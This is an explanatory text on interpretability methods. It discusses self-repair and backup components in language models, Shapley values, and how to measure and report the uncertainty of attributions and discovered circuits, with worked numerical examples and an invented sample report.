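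Two mechanisms could explain the max example. Both components may write the answer, with a later layer taking the larger value, or *a* may write the answer and *c* may write it only when *a* is missing. In both cases the output is 6 with both components, 6 with either one and 0 with neither. No score that uses only these outputs, including the Shapley value, can distinguish the working component from the spare. To do that, we have to look at what each component writes in the intact run.

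Mueller says that ablating components one at a time would reveal the preempting cause but not the backup. This holds only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would hide the loss of the first component. He notes that researchers had found backups in language models, but that as of 2024 nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large one. When components have the same effect, their effects usually add together, so each still has some measurable effect.

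Whether two components are redundant can also depend on the inputs. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model predict the name of a country. The two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a broader set would show that they differ.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To check whether they had missed any others, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. After the ablation, other heads had large direct effects on the answer, and they named the eight strongest "backup name movers".

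Only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, which in these sentences meant copying the wrong name.

A circuit without backups can be perfectly faithful, so Wang and colleagues proposed a further test, completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit. For every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

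|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the circuit for the max example contains only *a*, and K is also *a*, then the circuit outputs 0 and the model still outputs 6. Output stands in for logit difference here, and the score of 6 reveals the missing component.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when they searched for damaging subsets by adding one head at a time, they found scores as high as 3.09, compared with the model's full logit difference of 3.56. Even with the eight backup heads included, the circuit did not predict how the model would respond to every ablation.

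### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. They gave the model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated, which they did by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

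In one study, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers. This was unexpected, because ablation also deprives later layers of information, which should make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the answer, also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this study as finding that later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Under ablation, a layer that adds 1 to the logit would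 then appear to add only 0.3.

### Measuring self-repair

Whole layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on one million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text used to train the model. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

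self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it removes all of this direct effect. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B and other models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. An average rate of repair therefore can't be used to correct an individual score. If later components restore 70% of the effect on average, dividing an ablation score by 0.3 would give a badly wrong estimate on many tokens.

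Rushing and Nanda propose two mechanisms. One is the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. A useful head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to shorten the stream and reduce S to a smaller value S′. The model then divides everything by a smaller number, which enlarges what the other components have already written. If nothing else responds to the ablation,

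change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a change in direct effect of −0.5, this gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has taken over its function.

The amount of this repair depends on the baseline. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S fell on 91% when the baseline was values from other text, 99% when it was the average and 100% when it was zero.

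Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call this only a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation accounts for 30 of those 60 points, normalisation provides half of the self-repair rather than 30%.

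The other mechanism, anti-erasure, involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

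The self-repair formula gives 0.7 in this example, as it would if a backup had supplied 0.7 after the ablation. With erasure, the intact model was already cancelling most of the head's contribution, so 0.3 is a fair measure of how much the head raised the logit. But with a backup, the head added 1 to the answer's logit in the intact model, and 0.3 is what the model loses once the backup has responded. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a perfectly repaired head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and we can't tell which from its ablation score.

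Cancellation may be common in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2 with nothing ablated. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Their measure covers everything a layer writes, so it doesn't show how much of the support for a particular answer is cancelled.

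Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about finding circuits despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes ten times as much as another and loses 70% of its apparent effect, it still scores three times as high. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit, and in tasks where repair is almost complete.

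### Removing the backups too

Repair is almost complete on the indirect object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured it again in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight known backups were already contributing 0.57 directly before the ablation, and this rose to 1.68 after it.

Gong and colleagues then ablated all 11 heads together. This did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so the single-head scores accounted for only about half of what the group contributed.

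### Correlated input features

Input features that carry the same information create a similar problem, as in Lin and colleagues' pair of logistic regressions. The way a model divides weight between such features can also change how they rank against an unrelated one. Suppose a bank's data include yearly income, monthly income and years in the current job, all on comparable scales. The two income features are identical, and neither is related to years in the job. The right lending score is 5 × income + 3 × years. Two linear models can both compute it exactly:

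| Model | Yearly income | Monthly income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One income feature has all the weight | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| The two income features share the weight | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

For an applicant who is one unit above a baseline of zero on every feature, these weights are also the attributions. The first model assigns all of income's importance to yearly income, while the second splits it between the two income features. Years in the job therefore ranks first in the second model, even though income matters more overall. Weight decay favours the split because 2.5² + 2.5² is less than 5².

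One way to check for redundancy is to remove the top feature, retrain the model and see whether the other features keep their order. In the first model, removing yearly income moves all of its weight to monthly income, which rises from 0 to 5 and overtakes years in the job. In the second model, years in the job is the top feature, and removing it leaves the two income features tied as before. The check reveals the second model's redundancy only if we continue down the ranking and remove one of the income features, which raises the other to 5.

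As with Tian's networks, retraining shows what a new model could use instead, so a changed ranking doesn't mean the original scores were wrong.

### Are Shapley values a remedy?

Shapley values avoid the worst failure of single ablations, which is giving two interchangeable components scores of zero even when removing both would change the model's output. But computing exact Shapley values for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would require the model's output for all 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) sets of heads.

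In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets or orders. Each random order takes about 144 model runs, so 100 orders take about 14,400 runs per prompt. In the max example, a component contributes 6 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3. The standard error after 100 orders is therefore 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish 3 from 0 but not to rank components with similar scores.

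Sampling also creates unusual internal states. When heads are added in random order, on average about half of the other heads are still missing when a given head joins. A model missing that many heads may behave quite differently from the intact one, so the average includes many effects that have little to do with ordinary use.

A more basic difficulty is that Shapley values split credit among copies. Suppose the output is 3 times the largest of seven components, each equal to 2, plus a separate component *b* equal to 1. The seven copies supply 6 of the total output of 7, but each has a Shapley value of only 6/7, about 0.86, while *b* has a value of 1. A circuit that keeps only components with values of at least 1 would contain *b* alone and produce an output of 1. With two copies instead of seven, each would have a value of 3, and the circuit would contain both as well as *b*.

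An even split is reasonable if the aim is to divide up a joint effect. If the aim is to find out whether the model depends on a function, it is better to treat the copies as one component and remove them together, which gives 6 however many copies there are. This requires knowing which components belong together. Testing every group is infeasible, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than a million billion sets of 11.

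## How can the uncertainty of an attribution be measured and reported?

Whether researchers score one attention head or a group of them, they usually publish a single number. Three things make that number uncertain:

- The researchers tested only a sample of the inputs that their claim covers.
- Their method may only approximate the effect, for example with a gradient.
- The score depends on assumptions such as the baseline, and another reasonable choice would give another score.

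More inputs reduce the sampling error, and a better method reduces the approximation error. The attribution still depends on assumptions, so a small margin of error can give false confidence.

### An interval for one score

Suppose a researcher patches a head on 100 prompts, and the logit difference falls by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60 across prompts. The standard error of the average is 0.60/√100 = 0.06, so the 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or 0.28 to 0.52. If she repeated the study many times with fresh prompts from the same population, about 95% of such intervals would contain the population average. The interval describes only the average effect, and effects on individual prompts can fall well outside it. If they are roughly normally distributed, this head works against the right answer on about a quarter of the prompts.

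A rival head has an average effect of 0.35. To compare it with the first head, she takes the difference between their effects on each prompt. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, so their average has a standard error of 0.03 and an interval of −0.01 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so she can't confidently rank the rival below the first head. She would need about 140 prompts to rank the two heads confidently, if the averages and the spread stayed the same.

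Pairing helps because both heads tend to have large effects on the same prompts. If she had measured them on separate sets of prompts, and the rival's effects also had a standard deviation of 0.60, the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.22. She would then need about 1,100 prompts for each head.

Suppose she then switches to another baseline and the first head's score drops to 0.10. Neither interval accounted for the effect of changing the baseline. Using 10,000 prompts would have narrowed the original interval to 0.39 to 0.41, which is even further from 0.10.

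### Testing many components at once

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about seven as significant. The Bonferroni correction corrects for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to about 3.6, which widens the first head's interval to between 0.19 and 0.61. For all 32,491 connections in the model, the multiplier is about 4.8.

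Selecting the component with the highest estimated effect also biases that estimate upward. If all 144 heads had a true effect of zero and their estimates were independent, each with a standard error of 0.06, the highest estimate would be about 0.16 on average. A researcher can avoid this bias by using one set of prompts to choose the head and another to measure its effect.

### Selection frequencies

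A circuit is a set of components, so it has no standard error. But a researcher can find a circuit for each of many bootstrap datasets and record the share of these circuits that include each component. With 100 prompts, a bootstrap dataset contains about 63 distinct prompts on average, some of them repeated.

Suppose a circuit keeps every head with an average effect above 0.30, and each average has a standard error of 0.06. A head with an average of 0.40 will be in about 95% of the bootstrap circuits, one with 0.35 in about 80%, and one with 0.29 in about 43%. A diagram of the original circuit would show the first two as equally certain members and leave out the third.

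Measuring an attribution's uncertainty need not take much computation. If the method averages a score over prompts, the researcher can store each prompt's scores and recalculate only the averages.

The draws should reflect how she collected the data. If her 100 prompts came from five sentence templates, drawing individual prompts would underestimate how much the circuit could change with new templates. She should draw whole templates instead, although five are too few for a reliable estimate.

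### Is an overlap of 0.8 enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found from at least 100 bootstrap datasets have a mean pairwise Jaccard index above 0.8. Researchers whose circuit falls short would add a warning about the circuit's structure. Of the eight combinations of model and task the team tested, only GPT-2 small's single-connection circuit for subject–verb agreement meets the standard.

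A circuit's size affects how easily it can pass. The table compares two circuits of equal size, with some connections swapped for others.

| Connections in each circuit | Jaccard index after one swap | Most swaps that keep the index above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 111 |

The circuits must share about eight-ninths of their connections, whatever their size. But one borderline connection can make a circuit of three fail, while a circuit of 100 can differ in several and still pass. This matters in practice because the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama Instruct with different settings had between 3 and 33 connections.

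Circuits that include most of the network can pass an overlap test by chance. If two circuits each contain a random 90% of the components, their Jaccard index will be about 0.82.

The mean can also hide the presence of two different circuits. Suppose 90% of the bootstrap datasets produce one circuit and 10% produce another that shares nothing with it. Then 82% of pairs match perfectly and the rest don't overlap, so the mean index is 0.82. On the indirect object task in Llama, Méloux and colleagues found a mean of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the mean alone is a poor guide to how much a typical pair overlaps.

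For these reasons 0.8 is a poor pass mark, but the index is still worth reporting. It is more informative when given with the circuit's size, the overlap expected by chance and the selection frequencies.

### Tests for a circuit that has already been found

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model did well, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

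One such test could compare the proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size, using the same p-value formula as the comparison with random networks. If 3 out of 200 random circuits preserve the behaviour at least as well as the proposed circuit, the p-value is about 0.02.

As Méloux and colleagues point out, Shi's tests apply to a fixed circuit, so they don't measure how much the circuit would change with another sample of prompts. The bootstrap measures this but doesn't test faithfulness, so a study needs both.

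### Errors from the method

A bootstrap over prompts does not detect an error that recurs on every prompt. In the squared toy model, the gradient estimate for *a* was 84 and the exact effect was 48. On many similar inputs, the estimates would all be close to 84, so the bootstrap would give a narrow interval near 84. To detect the error, the researcher has to calculate exact effects for a random sample of components and compare them with the estimates.

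Sampled Shapley values have random errors, which are easier to estimate. KernelSHAP, a common method for input features, runs the model with random sets of features present and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. In 2021, Ian Covert and Su-In Lee showed how to estimate the error of this regression and stop sampling once the error is small enough. They also reduced the error by pairing each random set with the set of all the other features.

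We can apply the same idea to random orders by pairing each order with its reverse. In the 3 max(*a*, *c*) example, every such pair averages exactly 3, which is the Shapley value.

An interval calculated across prompts can include the error from using random orders. Suppose the random orders add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.30 to each prompt's score. The standard deviation across prompts then rises from 0.60 to √(0.60² + 0.30²) = 0.67, and the standard error of the average rises from 0.06 to 0.067. But if the researcher uses the same random orders for every prompt, the errors may be similar across prompts, in which case adding prompts won't average them out.

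### Bayesian explanations

LIME, a popular method for explaining a single prediction, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. Repeating the process with new random copies gives different coefficients. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold.

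EAGLE, a method from Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, uses the same kind of regression. If **z**ᵢ is an altered copy, yᵢ is the model's output on it, and π(**z**ᵢ) is its weight, the regression assumes that

yᵢ = **z**ᵢ·φ + noise, where the noise has variance σ²/π(**z**ᵢ).

The coefficients φ start with a prior distribution centred on zero. After the queries, their estimate is φ̂ = VZᵀW**y** with V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹, where the rows of Z are the copies, W holds their weights and **y** holds their outputs. The covariance of the coefficients, which measures their uncertainty, is σ²V. For example, suppose there is one feature and 99 copies, each with *z* = 1 and a weight of 1. Then V is 1/100, so the coefficient has a standard deviation of σ/10, and its estimate is 99% of the average output because the prior pulls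 it towards zero.

EAGLE also chooses which copies to try. At each step it looks for those with the highest value of π(**z**) × **z**ᵀV**z**, where π(**z**) is the copy's weight and **z**ᵀV**z** measures how uncertain the regression still is about the output there. For example, a distant copy with an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a nearby copy with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8 scores 0.16, so EAGLE chooses the nearby copy. Slack's method for choosing copies leaves out the weight and would choose the distant one.

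Chugh and colleagues ran EAGLE repeatedly on the same inputs and measured how well the five highest-scoring features agreed between runs. EAGLE's average Jaccard index was between 0.775 and 0.861 on six datasets, and on four of them it was the highest of the nine methods. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty as much as the Bayesian version of LIME did with 500.

They also prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ν², where ν is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many queries. The proof assumes that the model's output is a linear function plus random noise, and that the queries cover every direction well enough.

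When the model is not linear, a credible interval can shrink around a misleading score. Suppose the output is *z*² and the copies are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting slope is zero, and more copies narrow the interval around zero, even though moving *z* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. A stronger prior also narrows the interval without adding evidence. The main experiments measured agreement between runs and the fall in uncertainty, neither of which shows how often the intervals contain the right score.

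### Explaining a prediction's uncertainty is a different task

Attribution methods can also explain why a model's prediction is uncertain. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to construct a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate. It calculates how the width of this range depends on which features the model can use, and divides the change in width among the features with Shapley values.

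For example, suppose a model predicts a range for a house's price. The range is £100,000 wide with no features, £60,000 with floor area, £90,000 with the building's age and £50,000 with both. Floor area narrows the range by £40,000 whether we add it first or second, and age narrows it by £10,000, so their Shapley values are −£40,000 and −£10,000. These values describe how each feature changes the model's uncertainty, but calculating them adds no error because we use both orders instead of sampling them.

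An ensemble is a group of models trained or sampled to do the same task. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) use an earlier method that explains each member's prediction separately and measures how much each feature's attribution varies across the ensemble. We would normally treat this variance as uncertainty about the attribution, but the method uses it as the feature's contribution to the prediction's uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues note that this is valid only if the attributions are linear in the prediction and add up to it, which rules out versions of LIME and SHAP that rely on random sampling.

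The variances of separate features' scores can mislead because they leave out how the scores vary together. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives two features scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Each feature's score has a variance of 1, but the scores add up to a prediction of 4 in both members, so the prediction doesn't vary. The covariance between the scores is −1, and the four entries of the covariance matrix add up to the prediction's variance, 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

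### Sweeps and partial rankings

The most direct way to check an assumption is to change it and recalculate the scores. For example, a researcher might repeat an ablation with zero, mean and counterfactual baselines. Méloux and colleagues recommend also varying the strength of the counterfactual, and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only one choice of settings.

The range of scores from such a sweep covers only the settings the researcher tried, and it is not a confidence interval. If a head scores 0.40 with one baseline and 0.10 with another, we have no reason to think the right score lies between them. The two scores measure the head's effect against different baselines, and their average, 0.25, measures neither effect. It is better to report both scores, each with its own sampling interval, and say which conclusions hold for both.

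When the uncertain assumption is the model itself, the sweep can cover the Rashomon set, which contains all models that are almost equally accurate. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance a feature has across these models. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed keeping only the statements that hold for all of them, which gives a partial ranking that leaves some features unordered.

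For example, the logistic regressions based on Lin and colleagues' pair split a weight of 5 between two identical features in different ways. If every feature equals 1 and the baseline is zero, all these models rank the feature with a weight of 3 above the one with a weight of 1, and the two identical features together above both. Neither identical feature can be ranked on its own, because its weight differs between models.

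These ranges depend on which kinds of model the researcher considers and how much accuracy a model may lose. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy lets in more models, so the ranges either stay the same or widen.

### Interval-valued SHAP

Searching through all good models can take a lot of computation. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of how far a decision tree's SHAP values could move if a few more patients joined the training data. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves by a series of tests such as "is glucose below 120?". If a leaf contains N training cases and *n* of them have the disease, the tree gives new patients in that leaf a disease probability of *n*/N.

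1. The user chooses a number *s* of imaginary patients whose diagnoses are unknown.
2. If *m* of them join a leaf, its probability can be anywhere from *n*/(N + *m*), if none has the disease, to (*n* + *m*)/(N + *m*), if all do.
3. For a fixed tree, a feature's SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities. The lowest value comes from using the lower limit in leaves with positive weights and the upper limit in leaves with negative weights.
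4. The algorithm places the imaginary patients one at a time in whichever leaf lowers the SHAP value most. Each extra patient has less effect on a leaf than the one before, which guarantees that this finds the worst placement.
5. It repeats the process in the other direction to find the highest value.

Suppose a tree splits only on glucose. Its low-glucose leaf has 40 patients, 8 of them with diabetes, and its high-glucose leaf has 10 patients, 7 of them with diabetes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3, so the SHAP value of glucose for a high-glucose patient is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If we add two imaginary patients, both go to the smaller, high-glucose leaf. That leaf's predicted probability of diabetes can then range from 7/12 to 9/12, and the SHAP value from 0.31 to 0.44.

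For a single tree, the SHAP value stays within the interval wherever the *s* patients go and whatever their diagnoses, and it can reach either end. For a random forest, which averages many trees, the worst-case interval still contains every possible value but may be wider than necessary. Zhu and colleagues also offer a narrower interval that averages over random placements instead of taking the worst case, so it doesn't cover every arrangement.

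They trained a tree on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients and explained a prediction that one patient was healthy, with *s* = 2. Glucose had a score of 0.137 (interval 0.133 to 0.141) and body mass index had a score of 0.130 (interval 0.122 to 0.135). No other feature's interval went above 0.073, so glucose and body mass index were the top two features throughout their intervals, although these overlapped.

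Overlapping intervals don't prove that two features can swap ranks, because glucose's lowest score and body mass index's highest may come from different arrangements. As with the two heads, a direct test uses the difference between the scores. Zhu and colleagues show that their algorithm can also calculate an interval for this difference, but in their experiments they used the simpler comparison of separate intervals.

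Across four datasets, the attributions of features with wider intervals also tended to vary more between 100 models retrained on bootstrap samples. The rank correlation between interval width and this variation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests. This suggests that the intervals identify the less stable features well, especially in forests. But rank correlation ignores scale, so the result would be the same if every interval were ten times too narrow.

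The guarantee covers changes in the scores when patients are added, but not when records are corrected or deleted. It also assumes that the tree's tests stay fixed, whereas retraining could choose different ones. The comparison population and the treatment of missing features must stay the same too, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes caused by switching between marginal and conditional removal.

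### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee for circuits when someone edits the dataset. An edit is adding, deleting or replacing one example. Their procedure works with any discovery method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples by deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the discovery method on every subsample.
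3. Include a component if the evidence shows that the method selects it in more than a share τ of all possible subsamples.
4. Exclude it if the method leaves it out in more than a share τ.
5. Otherwise, abstain. The final circuit leaves these components out too.

A Bonferroni correction can cover all the decisions at once, so that with 99.9% confidence none of them rests on a wrong estimate of a component's share. The certified number of edits is

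*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

This follows from applying the same random deletions to the original dataset and to one with *r* edits. With a probability of at least *p*ʳ, the deletions remove every edited example, leaving two identical subsamples. A component's selection rate can therefore differ between the datasets by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A rate above τ in the original dataset stays above one half after the edits if τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least one half. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, a rate of 0.90 would still be at least 0.53 after nine edits. Ten edits could lower it to just under 0.50, so the largest *r* that meets this condition is 9.

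Anani and colleagues prove only that most subsamples continue to favour the same decision. They state a stronger theorem, that a certified component keeps its certified status and so the circuit stays the same, but this can fail. For example, suppose the method selects a connection in 92% of subsamples, and someone adds a prompt that makes the method drop the connection whenever a subsample includes that prompt. The prompt is deleted from 95% of subsamples, so the selection rate falls to 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874. This is below the 0.90 threshold, so the procedure now abstains and the circuit changes, even though the method still selects the connection in most subsamples.

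The certified circuits were smaller than those from a single run of the same discovery method. For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG and tuned *p* and τ for each task. In the table, size is the share of the model's 32,491 connections that the circuit includes at its highest accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, certified | Size, single run | Size, certified | Certified edits |
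|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 12.9% | 9 |
| Indirect object, longer prompts | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 50 |

The last two rows use *p* = 0.99 on datasets of only 100 prompts, which leaves an average of one prompt in each subsample and none in about 37% of them. The method can then select a component in more than 85% or 90% of subsamples only if it also selects that component from an empty dataset, or if the researchers discard the empty subsamples. Discarding them would change the probabilities behind the formula for *r*. Such heavy deletion also tests something different from an ordinary average, because each component has to be selected repeatedly from one or two prompts.

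The image results also need caution because Anani and colleagues made a separate circuit for each class and tested it only on images of that class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, certified circuits in ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. Accuracy so far above the full network's is also a sign that a circuit doesn't match what the network does.

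Most of the image experiments certified only one edit, using 50 images per class. Certifying more edits requires more deletion, which worked well only with larger datasets. Drawing a fresh sample of 100 prompts could amount to 100 edits, which none of these certificates covers. The certificates also don't establish whether a component would stay in the circuit with another baseline, metric, gradient estimate or set of weights.

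The procedure can be fast. By storing each image's scores, Anani and colleagues completed 1,000 runs in 2.4 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes without storage. A single run took 1 second.

### An example report

The invented report below continues the example of the two heads, here called A and B. In this example, the researcher scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the same prompts.

| Item | Entry |
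|---|---|
| Question | How much does each head contribute to the right name's lead over the wrong one? |
| Model | GPT-2 small, one published set of weights |
| Inputs | 100 indirect object prompts, drawn independently from one generator |
| Output metric | Logit difference |
| Main baseline | The head's value on a prompt with the names swapped |
| Approximation | None: each head patched separately on every prompt |
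| Effect of head A | 0.40 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.52; 0.19 to 0.61 after correction for 144 heads) |
| Head A minus head B | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11), paired by prompt |
| Head A with mean ablation | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16; −0.01 to 0.21 after correction) |
| Head A minus head B with mean ablation | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Circuit | The ten heads with average effects above 0.30 under the main baseline |
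| Selection frequency, 1,000 bootstrap datasets | Head A 95%, head B 80% |
| Mean Jaccard index of the bootstrap circuits | 0.74 (about 0.04 expected for random sets of ten heads) |
| Faithfulness on 100 new prompts | The circuit recovers 78% of the logit difference (70% to 86%) |
| Not tested | Joint ablation of A and B, other sentence templates, retrained models |
| Supported | Patching head A from a name-swapped prompt lowers the logit difference on average |
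| Not supported | That head A matters more than head B, or that these ten heads are the only circuit for the task |
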